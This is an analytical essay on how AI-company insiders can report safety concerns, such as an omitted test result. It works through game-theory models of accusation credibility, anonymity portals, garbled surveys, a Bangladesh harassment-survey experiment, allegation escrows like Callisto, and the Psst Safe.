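The four-person example fits neither model well, because in both models each accuser has a separate incident to report, whereas the engineer and the three colleagues all know about the same omission. The manager can't reduce the number of witnesses by committing fewer offences, because one omission already has three witnesses besides the manager.

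In this respect the engineer is closer to Lee and Suen's true victim. If the omission is real, there are certainly people who could confirm it. If the engineer invented it, someone else would have to be willing to lie to confirm it. So *p* is close to 1 and *q* is probably small, which should make a lone report stronger evidence than in the worked example. With *p* = 0.9, *q* = 0.1 and the same discount factor, one report has a ratio of about 5.4 and raises a 10% probability to 37%.

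If no second report follows within a period, the model's ratio falls to 0.83 and the probability to 8%, lower than it was before the engineer spoke. The probability falls this far because everyone in the model who can support a report does so. We have no reason to expect that of the engineer's colleagues. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that each of the three has only a 10% chance of backing a true report, and that none would back a false one. All three would then stay silent 73% of the time even if the engineer were right, so their silence should lower the probability from the same 37% only to about 30%.

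Ercole's model of a hospital in Britain's National Health Service, set out in *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026), comes closer to the example. One person reports a violation, and each colleague has an imperfect private impression of how serious it is. The colleagues decide at the same moment whether to back the report, and managers accept it only if enough of them do. In equilibrium, colleagues back the report only if the violation looks more serious than a cutoff:

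cutoff = [*k* + *S* + (*s* / (1 − *s*)) × *D*] / *B*

Here *k* is the trouble of speaking up, *S* is the harm a witness can expect from scrutiny of their own conduct, and *s* is the share of colleagues whose support managers require. *D* is a colleague's gain from staying silent if managers reject the report, and *B* is the credit for backing a report that managers accept.

If we invent the values *k* = 1, *S* = 2, *D* = 3 and *B* = 1, the cutoff is 6 when managers need half the colleagues and 12 when they need three-quarters. Without the scrutiny, the cutoffs would be 4 and 10. The formula doesn't include the reporter's own risk of dismissal, so protecting the reporter's job may produce more reports without producing more support for them.

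The scrutiny term seems important in the engineer's case. The editor and the colleague who checked the analysis may both have to explain why they let the published version pass, so they could believe the engineer completely and still have good reason to say nothing. In Ercole's model, colleagues can also build a documented case against the reporter, which would make a true report look worse than silence. But the model assumes a large number of colleagues, and the engineer has three, so the formula is at best a rough guide.

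Agreement among colleagues may also fail to persuade managers. Ercole cites the Countess of Chester Hospital, where several consultants warned about deaths among newborns. Executives sent them into mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing.

The models also omit honest mistakes. Lee and Suen's false accusers know that the accused is innocent, but an engineer who is wrong about a test has more likely misread it. A colleague who worked from the same flawed analysis could make the same mistake, in which case their agreement would add little. Much of what Ilya Sutskever told OpenAI's board had this weakness because it came from Mira Murati. Someone who checks the logs independently adds more than someone who relies on the engineer's summary.

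Logs also affect the engineer's credibility indirectly. Lee and Suen note that when false accusers risk being found out, they report less often, which makes the remaining reports more believable. An employee who claims that a particular result is missing from a particular document can easily be caught if the claim is a lie. Even before opening the files, the board member should therefore believe that claim more than an equally uncorroborated one that nobody could check.

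### Have experiments tested this?

No published experiment seems to test either prediction directly. Lee and Suen, Pei and Strulovici, and Ercole all reason from theory. The real cases they mention, such as Bill Cosby's, fit more than one explanation. Andrea Constand accused Cosby in 2005 and three others followed within the year, but prosecutors did not charge him until 2015, after more than 50 women had come forward. The delays might come from fear, free-riding or doubt that anyone would listen.

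Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, instead attribute the silence to people's uncertainty about whether others will report and support them. In their model, underreporting happens only when misconduct is widespread, which is when a victim has the most potential allies. According to the Rotman School of Management's *Game theory shows why sexual misconduct is underreported*, this is also why awareness campaigns can help. Lee and Suen, by contrast, would expect a likely ally to encourage an early report. The difference may arise because later victims in Lee and Suen's model see the first report and always join in, so an early reporter need only wonder whether another victim exists.

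The closest laboratory evidence, from *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018), is about reports in general. Participants could report misconduct to a prosecutor. Protecting whistleblowers led to more reports, but some of these were unfounded, which gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. This supports the models' shared assumption that people judge a report partly by who else might have made it. The experiment doesn't show whether people making true reports go first more often than people making false ones.

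A direct test would have to vary the chance that a second witness exists, then compare how quickly people with true and false accusations report. One version could give each witness a separate incident, as in the two main models, and another could let several people see the same incident. The second version would tell us more about the engineer's situation.

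## How far does anonymity protect someone when few people know?

The engineer in the four-person example could report the missing test result without giving a name. According to *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the vast majority of new clients at Psst, the nonprofit that helps technology insiders, want to stay anonymous. Mark MacGann, a former Uber executive who gave journalists more than 100,000 company records, advises others to stay anonymous because being a named whistleblower "completely transforms your life".

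The recipient of an anonymous report doesn't know who wrote it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows and must not tell. Unlike anonymity, confidentiality therefore depends on a careful and loyal recipient. But in both cases the manager may read the report, or hear the questions that follow from it, and work out who could have written it.

### How a two-way portal works

An unsigned letter is anonymous, but the person who receives it can't ask the writer anything. GlobaLeaks, free software that news organisations, companies and public agencies use to collect reports, solves this problem. After the reporter submits a web form and any documents, the software displays a random 16-digit number that works as an anonymous login. The reporter can use it to return, read questions from whoever handles the report, and reply. GlobaLeaks' *User Features* also lists an option to reveal one's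 identity later, so someone can start anonymously and switch to a confidential report once they trust the recipient.

GlobaLeaks' *Application security* says the software avoids logging technical details that could identify the reporter. An ordinary web form that forwards messages by email gives no such protection, and the developers advise against using one.

The European Union has had a portal of this kind for AI insiders since late November 2025. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, it is open to people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models or certain AI systems, including employees, contractors and shareholders. They can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to report violations of the EU's AI Act, follow the report's progress and answer questions, all without giving a name. The Commission's separate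 *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details. Companies also run anonymous channels, such as OpenAI's hotline, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to offer one.

These systems can hide a name and an internet connection. They can't hide the fact that the report describes something only four people knew.

### Four suspects

Suppose the engineer uses such a portal, and a board member then asks the manager why the test result is missing. Someone who knew only that four people had the information would see a 1/4 chance that any one of them wrote the report. The manager is one of the four and knows they didn't write it, so they would see a 1/3 chance for each of the other three. If 400 people had known about the test, the 1/4 chance would be 1/400.

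Any further clue changes these odds. Suppose the engineer had already objected to the manager in person, as insiders often do before they report elsewhere, and the manager now thinks the engineer six times as likely as either of the others to have written the report. The manager would then put the probability that the engineer wrote it at 6/8, or 75%. So an anonymous channel protects people best if they use it before objecting openly.

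Access records are another clue, because they show who opened a file and when. Writing style is a clue too, since colleagues may recognise a favourite phrase. Both can mislead, because the engineer had to open the test logs to do the job, and people who work together often write alike.

Software can make this kind of search much faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal leakers* repeats a claim first published by The Information. When a news article reveals internal matters, OpenAI's security team reportedly feeds the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents, Slack messages and emails, and that suggests who had access to the published details. The claim comes from one unnamed person and concerns leaks to the press, and it is unclear whether the method has caught anyone. Still, an employee deciding whether to use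 an anonymous channel may reasonably wonder whether the employer would treat an internal report the same way.

Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that technology companies responded to earlier leaks by restricting information and watching employees more closely, and that insiders now hold "fewer and fewer big pieces of the puzzle". Restricting information also weakens anonymity, because fewer people know each piece.

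A manager who wants to retaliate doesn't need proof. If only three people knew, a one in three suspicion might be enough to leave someone off the next project. The manager could easily pick the wrong person and punish the editor or the colleague who checked the analysis for a report they didn't make. The manager could also punish all three.

### When the investigation gives the reporter away

Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, cite two studies in which stronger guarantees of anonymity did little to make people more willing to report. They suspect this is because often very few people know about the misconduct. Their clearest example is a police patrol, where only one officer sees what the other does.

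Their model has an overseer, an official who may be corrupt, and one witness. Suppose the overseer investigates whenever the witness complains and never otherwise. If an investigation begins, the official knows that the witness has complained. The official can therefore threaten in advance to retaliate severely if one begins, so the witness keeps quiet and no investigation takes place. The official never has to carry out the threat, and so loses nothing by making it.

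The overseer can undermine the official's threat against the witness by sometimes investigating without a complaint. The witness then risks retaliation even after staying quiet, so silence protects them less. The official sometimes has to retaliate against a witness who obeyed, and retaliating hurts the official too. If these investigations are frequent enough, the official is better off not making the threat.

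In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example, a corrupt official loses twice as much from an investigation as the corruption brings in, so a 50% chance of investigation is just enough to deter it. The best policy is then to investigate half of all complaints and about 5% of cases without one. An overseer who investigated every complaint would have to investigate about 10% of cases without one to give the witness the same cover, so ignoring half the complaints halves the number of needless investigations. But an overseer who ignores complaints may look complicit, and Chassang and Padró i Miquel accept that a government might prefer to act on all of them.

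Chassang and Padró i Miquel give a British example. Until 2004, the panel that policed company accounts investigated only after a complaint, and it received about four complaints a year. A company's auditor is often the person who knows about bad accounts, so an investigation strongly suggested that the auditor had complained. The panel then began checking many companies every year whether or not anyone had complained, and complaints rose to about 50 a year from 2005 to 2011. They call this only a suggestive anecdote, since European accounting standards were changing at the same time.

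The same idea would work for the engineer. If the board regularly compared a random selection of safety reports with the underlying test logs, a question about the missing result would not prove that anyone had complained. Such checks might also find omissions that nobody reports. They would have to be routine before the engineer reported, because starting them the week after would expose the engineer.

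### Garbling

The overseer can also add the randomness when recording the answers. Suppose a company asks all its staff a yes-or-no question, such as whether their manager has threatened them. The system records every "yes" and a random selection of the "no" answers as complaints. This is called garbling, and it means that nobody who sees a complaint in the records can be sure the employee made it.

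Take 100 employees, 10 of whom truly complain, and a system that flips 20% of the other answers. It records the 10 real complaints and 18 false ones. A recorded complaint is therefore real with a probability of 10/28, or about 36%. The company can still work out the true share, because it knows the flipping rate:

true share = (recorded share − flipping rate) / (1 − flipping rate) = (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.10

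The protection is only partial. A manager who obtained the records would see a 36% chance, up from 10%, that any given one of the 28 people had complained, and would know that the other 72 had not. Eighteen of the 28 would be under suspicion even though they had said "no". Flipping half the "no" answers instead would lower the 36% to about 18% but make the totals less precise.

An older method, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, has the employee randomize the answer, for example by rolling a die in private and answering "yes" on a one or a two whatever the truth. A frightened employee can ignore the die and say "no". If everyone does that, a "yes" is once again incriminating. Chassang and Zehnder (2024) therefore predict that the older method will do no better than asking directly. In the laboratory experiments of *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, garbling by the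 system worked better than direct questions, although the older method did better than the theory predicts.

Garbling doesn't work well in very small groups. If the system records a false complaint for each employee without one 20% of the time, the chance that it records at least one complaint from four employees who have none is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Exactly one recorded complaint is almost as likely when nobody has complained (41%) as when one person has (51%), so it would raise a 10% suspicion of the manager to only about 12%. Among 400 employees with no complaints, the system would record about 80, typically give or take 8. If 5% of them had a real complaint, it would record about 96. From the difference, the company could tell that it probably had a problem, but not which managers were responsible.

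The engineer also wants to say more than "yes". Garbling can flip an answer, but it can't plausibly invent a detailed claim about a particular test, so it would give no cover to the engineer's report. A company could still use garbling to ask everyone who works on safety reports whether they know of a result that was wrongly left out.

### The experiment in Bangladesh

Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tested garbling at two factories of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Senior managers wanted to know how supervisors treated workers, but had good reason to doubt ordinary survey answers. In an earlier survey of garment workers, 20% said they had witnessed physical harassment, but only 1% said they had experienced it. No comparable study of an AI company seems to exist.

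Interviewers from a Bangladeshi research institute phoned workers outside working hours and asked whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. They surveyed 2,245 people, 63% of those they tried to recruit. The researchers later dropped 102, nearly all because one interviewer had not followed the procedure, which left 2,143.

The researchers randomly assigned each worker to direct questions or garbled ones, with a flipping rate of 20%. Interviewers explained the garbling to the workers who got it and told them that the system would record at least one in five answers as "yes". The researchers also varied whether the interviewer first chatted with the worker to build trust, and whether the survey asked for the worker's team and supervisor.

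| | "Yes" when asked directly | Increase from garbling, all workers | Increase, women | Increase, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 2.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 4.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 3.7 points | 9.2 points |

The increases for all workers are 45%, 290% and 271%. The last two are so large partly because very few workers said "yes" when asked directly. Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) later presented nearly identical estimates with wider margins of error. By those estimates, the increase for physical harassment could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 8 percentage points. Garbling very probably raised reporting, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and so is the difference between men and women.

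The friendly chat had no clear effect, and neither did leaving out the questions about team and supervisor. That more conventional form of anonymity had less effect than garbling here, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain the result. About 9% of the workers who got garbling got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but when the researchers counted them all as having said "no", the increases were still between 3.6 and 3.8 points. Workers in both groups also gave similar answers to a fourth sensitive question, about leave requests, which interviewers asked everyone directly. But interviewers also told the garbling group that the system was safe, and the researchers say this reassurance may explain part of the increases.

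A follow-up trial should help to settle this. In *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale*, Boudreau (2026) plans to compare higher and lower flipping rates among 5,377 workers in three to five factories. If a very low rate worked as well as a high one, the reassurance would probably matter more than the amount of statistical protection. The trial's registration, last updated in January 2026, contained no results.

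The experiment could not show whether the extra complaints were true. Workers had little reason to lie, since the company's executives saw only totals. That could change if a company acted on individual records. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers might then retaliate more harshly and that workers might falsely accuse supervisors. They suggest mild responses to garbled complaints, such as training or a more thorough yearly review, and rule out firing a manager on such evidence.

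Boudreau and colleagues also found that if one worker in a team reported sexual harassment, the chance that another surveyed worker in the team also did was only 8%. The chance was 14% for physical harassment and 17% for threats. They conclude that a rule requiring several victims would miss most cases. But these figures come from about seven workers per team, and the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of workers had been sexually harassed, as the garbled answers imply, a team of that size would have about four victims. Many workers who seemed to be the only victim in their team probably had fellow victims whom these figures leave out.

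### What anonymity costs

An investigator who can't identify the reporter may struggle to follow up. If the test logs contain dozens of runs, the board member will want to ask which one matters. A two-way portal lets the board member ask, but the engineer has to return to the portal to see the question, and a detailed answer may narrow the list of suspects. This is less of a problem when the report names a particular file that the board member can open.

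Anonymity also makes corroboration harder to recognise. Two anonymous reports about the same omission might come from two people or from one person who wrote twice, so the board member should give the second less weight than a second named report. The recipient can't tell what job the reporter does or how they know, which is one reason investigators tend to confirm anonymous reports less often than named ones. A colleague who wants to support the engineer openly may hesitate, because the manager could assume the colleague wrote the original report.

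Anonymity can also make retaliation harder to prove. Suppose the engineer reports anonymously in March and the company dismisses the engineer in June. A retaliation claim usually depends on showing that the employer knew, or at least believed, that this employee had made the report. The company can reply that it had no idea who wrote the anonymous report. Even if the manager guessed correctly and acted on that guess, the engineer would need a message or a witness to prove it.

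Giving the recipient one's name before any punishment helps a little. If the engineer had reported through a regulator's portal and given a name there in April, the regulator could confirm who wrote the report and when. The engineer would still have to show that the manager knew who wrote it. Signing an internal report from the start makes that much easier to prove, but the manager then knows whom to punish.

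## Does holding a report until a second one arrives bring more wrongdoing to light?

The engineer could also sign a report and leave it with someone who will hold it until a colleague leaves one about the same matter, then send both to the board together. If no colleague does, the manager never hears about it. Ayres and Unkovic proposed this arrangement, called an allegation escrow, in 2012 as a remedy for the first-mover disadvantage.

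### How an allegation escrow works

1. The engineer writes an account, says whom or what it concerns, and attaches any evidence. This is a deposit.
2. The escrow agent, a third party independent of the company, keeps the deposit sealed and checks whether any other deposit matches it.
3. When the number of matching deposits reaches the release threshold, usually two, the agent sends them all to a recipient named in advance, such as the board.
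4. The engineer can drop the condition at any time and have the report sent alone.

The engineer doesn't know whether someone has already deposited a report, so nobody has to decide to be first. Depositing one also lets the engineer find out whether the colleague who checked the analysis would help, without the risk of asking, because neither learns what the other has done unless both have deposited reports.

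A deposit is also a dated record. An account written the week the safety report came out is better evidence than a memory recalled two years later, and the agent's form can prompt the insider for details that a diary would leave out.

The protection weakens once the agent releases the reports, because they include the depositors' names. The manager can still retaliate, though against two people instead of one. Ayres and Unkovic mention that the Los Angeles police used to transfer officers to posts far from home if they reported misconduct. The two expect an escrow to make such informal punishment easier to prove, but not to end it.

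### Working through the simulation

Ayres and Unkovic used a simple simulation to see when an escrow would lead to more investigations. In it, a professor harasses up to four students, who decide independently what to do. One direct report is enough to start an investigation, and so is a set of matching deposits that reaches the threshold. Their main example uses these inputs:

- Without an escrow, 10% of victims report directly.
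- With an escrow, 5% of those people deposit instead.
- With an escrow, 15% of the people who would have stayed silent deposit.

Each person therefore has a 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% chance of reporting directly, a 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 14% chance of depositing a report, and a 76.5% chance of doing nothing.

Now suppose four people could report the same wrongdoing. Without an escrow, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34.4%. With an escrow and a threshold of two, an investigation fails to start in only two situations:

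- All four do nothing: 0.765⁴ = 34.2%
- One deposits and the other three do nothing: 4 × 0.14 × 0.765³ = 25.1%

These add up to 59.3%, so the chance of an investigation is 40.7%. The escrow loses about 1.5 percentage points because some people who would have reported directly deposit their reports instead, but matching deposits add about 7.8.

With a threshold of three, two deposits are no longer enough. The chance that exactly two people deposit and the other two do nothing is 6 × 0.14² × 0.765², or 6.9%. Subtracting this from 40.7% leaves 33.8%, slightly worse than having no escrow.

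| People who could report | Chance of investigation without an escrow | With an escrow, threshold of two | With an escrow, threshold of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 18.1% |
| 3 | 27.1% | 30.7% | 26.2% |
| 4 | 34.4% | 40.7% | 33.8% |

When only one person knows, the escrow can only do harm, because no second deposit can arrive to match the first. The manager is unlikely to report the omission, so the engineer's case belongs in the third row, where the gain is about 3.5 points.

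Investigators also get more evidence. Ayres and Unkovic calculate that when four people could report, an investigation that begins receives an average of 1.90 complaints with an escrow and 1.73 without one. These totals include complaints from people who come forward after learning that others have.

The escrow's benefit depends on most people being unwilling to report directly, and on few direct reporters switching to it. If 70% would report directly without it, the escrow lowers the chance of an investigation from 99.2% to 99.0% with four potential reporters, and from 70% to 66.5% with one. If only 10% would, as originally assumed, the escrow stops helping when about 40% of direct reporters switch with four potential reporters, or about 25% with three.

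These inputs are guesses, based on the typical answers Ayres and Unkovic got when they informally asked professors and students. They note that surveys of harassment victims suggest a direct reporting rate closer to 10% than 70%, but nobody had survey data on how people would use an escrow that did not yet exist. Nobody seems to have measured either rate among employees of AI developers.

The assumption of independence may also be wrong for a small team. An omission that troubles the engineer may well trouble the colleague who checked the analysis, which would make a match more likely than the table shows. If both depend on the same manager for their next promotion, they may both be afraid to deposit a report.

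### Reports that never match

In the main example, nearly three-quarters of deposits are orphaned reports, which stay in escrow because no match ever arrives. The share is 64% with four potential reporters and 74% with three. Requiring three matching reports instead of two raises the average share to 97%.

Suppose the engineer deposits a report and the two other potential reporters behave as in the simulation. There is a 26% chance that at least one of them also deposits, and a 15% chance that neither deposits but at least one reports openly, which starts an investigation without the engineer's help. In the remaining 59% of cases, nothing happens.

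A deposit leads to an investigation 41% of the time, compared with 20% if the engineer does nothing and 100% if the engineer reports directly. The 100% figure comes from the simulation's generous assumption that every direct report is investigated. A deposit therefore makes an investigation more likely if the engineer would otherwise have kept quiet, but much less likely if the engineer would have reported directly.

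Match rates vary widely among other kinds of escrow. Ayres and Unkovic describe one that let litigants in Nebraska deposit settlement offers, which would take effect only if the two sides' offers overlapped. Litigants deposited 252 offers, and only one case settled that way. At Yale in 2004, 773 people deposited the names of 5,143 classmates they would like to date, and the system found 856 mutual matches, so about a third of the entries matched. But users submitted more than six names each on average, which a person reporting misconduct can't do.

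Some unmatched reports may be better left in escrow. Ayres and Unkovic expect victims of blatant misconduct to report directly more often, while people who are unsure whether they saw anything wrong use the escrow. If nobody else was troubled by what the engineer saw, the omission may have been a reasonable editorial choice. But the lack of a second report is weak evidence of that, because most people in the simulation do nothing even when the wrongdoing is real.

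An escrow can also hurt people who don't use it, because a company's investigators may take a single report less seriously once the company has a system for producing pairs of reports. Pei and Strulovici quote Keith Hiatt, of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, who said that Callisto, an escrow for sexual assault reports, might "codify an entrenched attitude that women need to have corroborating evidence to be believed".

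### Do two escrowed reports prove as much as two open ones?

More investigations are useful only if investigators can tell true reports from false ones. In Lee and Suen's model, open reporting helps them do this because true victims expect more support than false accusers do, so they are more willing to risk a lone report.

An escrow removes the risk of reporting alone. Depositing a report has almost no downside for the accuser, who faces an investigation only after a second report has made action certain. Every true victim therefore deposits at once, but so does everyone with a grudge, so the authority can no longer learn anything from an accuser's willingness to go first. The only evidence in a matching pair of reports is that there are two accusers.

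In the earlier example, a second accuser existed for 30% of true victims and 10% of false accusers. If true and false accusers are equally common, two escrowed reports have a likelihood ratio of 0.3/0.1 = 3, compared with 8.1 for two prompt open reports and 6.8 for a prompt open report followed by a late one. The escrowed pair raises a starting probability of 10% to only 25%, while the open pairs raise it to 47% and 43%.

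The escrow backfires if two escrowed reports are too weak to make the authority act but two open ones are strong enough. With these numbers, that happens when the authority requires a probability of guilt above 25% but no higher than 43%. Even a matching pair in escrow would then achieve nothing, so nobody would deposit a report. Without the escrow, the same authority would sometimes receive the two open reports it needs. Lee and Suen prove that such a range of thresholds exists whenever a true victim's chance of having a fellow victim is two-thirds or less.

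With a slightly less demanding authority, the escrow catches more people of both kinds. Suppose it acts at some probability between 21% and 25%, which might be reasonable for opening an investigation. The model's formulas then give these results:

| | Open reports only | Escrow only |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people with at least one victim who face action | 7.0% | 17.6% |
| Innocent people with at least one potential false accuser who face action | 0.8% | 5.3% |

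The escrow catches about two and a half times as many guilty people and about six times as many innocent ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the action taken. A confidential check of test logs does little harm to an innocent manager, but a dismissal does a great deal.

Ayres and Unkovic argue the opposite, that escrowed reports are more credible, because someone who can't see an earlier deposit can't copy it. If two people independently describe the same unusual behaviour, the similarity is strong evidence that it happened.

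Reports in Lee and Suen's model contain only an accusation, so there is nothing to copy, whereas Ayres and Unkovic's argument depends mostly on the details in reports. For the engineer, the details matter more, because two deposits can both name the same test run and the same missing paragraph.

Collusion is a more serious problem on a small team. Ayres and Unkovic accept that two people could agree in advance to deposit matching lies, and they suggest checking whether the depositors ever lived in the same place or studied at the same time. The engineer and the colleague who checked the analysis sit in the same office, so this check would reveal nothing. Their matching reports would then be weaker evidence than they seem, unless each can point to records.

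### What a small risk of a leak does

Pei and Strulovici raise two concerns about secret accusations. First, somebody with a grudge can deposit an accusation in the hope that others will accuse the same person, rightly or wrongly, which is close to Lee and Suen's objection. Second, even a small chance of a leak exposes a depositor to some expected retaliation. That would restore the problems of Pei and Strulovici's main model, where severe punishment makes accusations nearly worthless.

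The size of the leak risk still matters to the person deciding whether to deposit. In the stag hunt example, a joint report was worth 2 to the engineer and a lone report cost 8, so the engineer needed an 80% chance of support to report openly. Suppose instead that the engineer deposits, and that a leaked deposit is as bad as a lone report. If the chance of a leak is *l* and the chance of a match is *m*, depositing is worthwhile when

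2*m* > 8 × *l* × (1 − *m*)

A deposit is worth making only if *m*, the chance of a match, is above 17% when the chance of a leak is 5%, or above 29% when it is 10%. The engineer's chance of a match in the simulation was 26%, so the engineer should deposit if the chance of a leak is 5% but not if it is 10%. A leak could come from the agent, or from the engineer's work laptop if the company monitors it.

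The objections in the two models partly conflict. In Lee and Suen's model, the burden of reporting helps because it discourages false accusers more than true ones. In Pei and Strulovici's model, it discourages true accusers more when punishments are severe, and they write that lowering it can make accusations more credible. A perfectly secure escrow would therefore weaken the evidence in the first model and could strengthen it in the second. The engineer's situation is closer to the first model.

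### Callisto

The best-known allegation escrow is Callisto, an American nonprofit's system for survivors of sexual assault. Its first version opened in 2015 at participating universities. A student could write a private, time-stamped record, send it to the university, or have the system hold it until another student named the same person. Lee and Suen report that eight universities had adopted it by late 2017.

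We can't tell from the number of universities using Callisto whether more offenders faced investigation. Counting matches wouldn't settle that either, because some of the matched students might have reported directly if Callisto had not existed. A proper test would compare all reports, direct and escrowed, at similar universities with and without the system, and follow them until the investigations ended. Without such a comparison, the case for escrows rests mainly on theory.

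Callisto later changed what happens after a match. In 2018 it began a pilot for the technology industry, covering sexual harassment and assault, which put matched survivors in touch with free lawyers instead of the institution where the offence took place. It then took the same approach in a new version for universities, open to any adult with an American college email address. By 2022, Callisto emailed two lawyers when it found a match. Each lawyer received one survivor's contact details, without the name of the accused, then told the survivor about the match and offered help.

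Ayres and Unkovic preferred to send matching reports straight to the authorities. They worried that if depositors could decide after a match, some would deposit only to find out who else had complained. Callisto's later design lets survivors decide after a match whether to report, which should make people less afraid to deposit. But a match no longer guarantees an investigation. If two matched people each independently chose to report 70% of the time and the case needed both, only 49% of matches would lead to an investigation.

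Callisto covers sexual misconduct, so it would not take the engineer's report. Its matching method also fits that report poorly. Users enter something unique to the accused, such as a phone number or a social media account, and the system looks for an identical entry, but a missing test result has no such identifier.

### Setting the threshold

The simulation favours a threshold of two for a developer's employees. Three people besides the manager know about the omission, so a threshold of three would require all of them to deposit a report, which happens about 0.3% of the time with the simulation's inputs. A higher threshold might reassure some people enough to deposit, but Ayres and Unkovic estimate that a threshold of three would work as well as two only if about 36% of otherwise silent people deposited, instead of 15%.

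Depositors could also choose their own thresholds. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (2018) describes an encrypted escrow that works this way, so a nervous employee could ask for four matching reports while a bolder one asks for two. Ayres and Unkovic show why this can confuse people. Suppose five people deposit in turn and choose 4, 99, 2, 3 and 4. The third person asked for only two reports, and two others are already in escrow, but neither of those depositors has agreed to be released in so small a group. The escrow releases nothing until the fifth deposit, when four people would each accept a group of four. The report from the person who chose 99 stays in escrow.

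On a team of four, a report that is held until a high number of matching reports arrive will probably never be released, and the depositor may not realise this. The form could ask how many other people know. If the answer is nobody, the agent should immediately tell the depositor that waiting is pointless and suggest another channel.

### Matching by person or by issue

In a harassment case, it is natural to match reports by the person accused. At an AI developer, the engineer might name the manager, the colleague might name the safety report, and the editor might complain about the company's review process. An exact comparison would find no match, even though all three were describing the same omission.

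If depositors label the same concern differently, most of the escrow's benefit can disappear. Suppose a concern has three equally plausible labels and each depositor picks one at random. With four potential reporters and a threshold of two, the chance of an investigation falls from 40.7% to 35.9%, barely above the 34.4% without an escrow.

*Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* reduces the problem by making depositors fill in fixed fields and choose the type and seriousness of the offence from a list. Fraud, for example, has separate entries for different amounts of money. A version for AI developers could ask for the model, the document and the kind of concern, such as a missing result or a skipped test. The engineer and the editor would probably give the same answers to the first two.

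Broad categories can instead match unrelated reports. If the only category were "safety testing", the agent might match the engineer's deposit with a complaint about slow computers in the test lab. The board would receive two unrelated reports, and each depositor would in effect be a lone reporter. The 2018 design relies on exact comparisons partly because a false match reveals a report too early.

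Two deposits can also concern the same person but differ too much in seriousness to be a good match. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of a professor whom one student accuses of demanding sex for grades and another accuses of telling crude jokes in lectures. Releasing both would leave the first student almost alone in making a serious accusation. Ayres and Unkovic would have the agent read the deposits and hold back poor matches and deposits made in bad faith. The agent would then see confidential material, and an employee who sends test logs to an outside agent may be breaking the company's rules. A short description that leaves out the result would often be enough for matching.

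Matching deposits by the person accused can miss a pattern across a department. If four employees each deposit a complaint about a different manager in the same department, no two deposits match. Ayres and Unkovic consider a second trigger, such as four deposits about one department within three years, but tentatively reject it as too complicated to explain. It may be more worthwhile at an AI developer, where complaints are often about how the company makes decisions and several managers may have been involved.

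### How long to keep a deposit

An escrow that keeps deposits indefinitely has more time to find matches, but the manager's memory of why the result was left out fades while the engineer's written account stays the same. Ayres and Unkovic suggest that people who fear a false accusation could deposit their own accounts while they still remember what happened. The manager could do this only if they had some reason to expect a complaint. Version histories and review comments would help both sides if the company keeps them.

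Ayres and Unkovic also slightly prefer to bar people from withdrawing a report for the first year or two after depositing it. Otherwise, someone could deposit a report, see whether it triggered a release, and withdraw it if it did not. But the rule might deter honest people, and Ayres and Unkovic admit they have no evidence on which effect is larger.

For a safety report, a year or two may be too long to wait. By then the developer may have replaced the model, the engineer may have left, and the legal deadline for some complaints may have passed. Ayres and Unkovic want the agent to warn depositors before a deadline so they can turn the deposit into a direct report. The agent could send a similar warning when the developer is about to release the model or start training its successor.

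### When waiting is dangerous

If the missing result shows that the model can plan serious cyberattacks, and the company is already selling access to it, the people at risk are outside the company and don't know a warning exists. In the simulation, about three-quarters of deposits from people in the engineer's position are never matched, so an escrow would hold back most such warnings.

An escrow is therefore a poor first choice for an urgent danger. Ayres and Unkovic would require depositors to acknowledge that only a direct report is certain to be read. An escrow agent for AI employees could also ask at the start whether anyone could be hurt before a matching report arrives and, if so, explain how to reach a regulator or the board that day.

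Depositors should also be able to release their own report whenever they like, an option Ayres and Unkovic favour. This lets an engineer who deposits a report in March go ahead alone in May, when the company announces a wider release. But it leaves the whole decision to the person who was afraid to report alone.

The agent could instead be allowed to override the threshold, but that would break the promise that persuaded people to deposit. If fear of an override cut the share of otherwise silent people who deposit from 15% to 10%, the chance of an investigation without any override, with three potential reporters, would fall from 30.7% to 28.2%. That would remove about 70% of the escrow's gain. The agent would also need the expertise to judge a test result, and an agent who holds only encrypted deposits could not read it.

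A fairer arrangement would let each person choose, when depositing a report, whether it could be sent alone. The engineer could tick a box that says "send this alone if the model is released to the public" or "send this alone if there is no match in 30 days". The agent would only need to check a date or a public announcement, and the original promise would still apply to anyone who left the boxes empty.

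## Which collective channels can AI insiders use, and how do they match reports?

The Psst Safe, which the nonprofit Psst opened in January 2025, seems to be the only service that now matches reports from AI insiders. Psst modelled it loosely on Callisto, but the Safe accepts any public-interest concern about technology companies or government. As in Callisto's later version, a match leads to a conversation with a lawyer.

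### From deposit to disclosure

The engineer would open the Safe on a personal device, because an employer can log visits from a work laptop. The engineer describes the concern and can tag it with the organisation, department and type of concern. The browser encrypts the description before sending it, and according to Psst only its legal team has the key. The company name and area of work stay unencrypted so the lawyers can look for matches.

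The deposit screen then gives the engineer three options for what happens next, as Psst explains there:

- The lawyers read the deposit straight away and offer advice.
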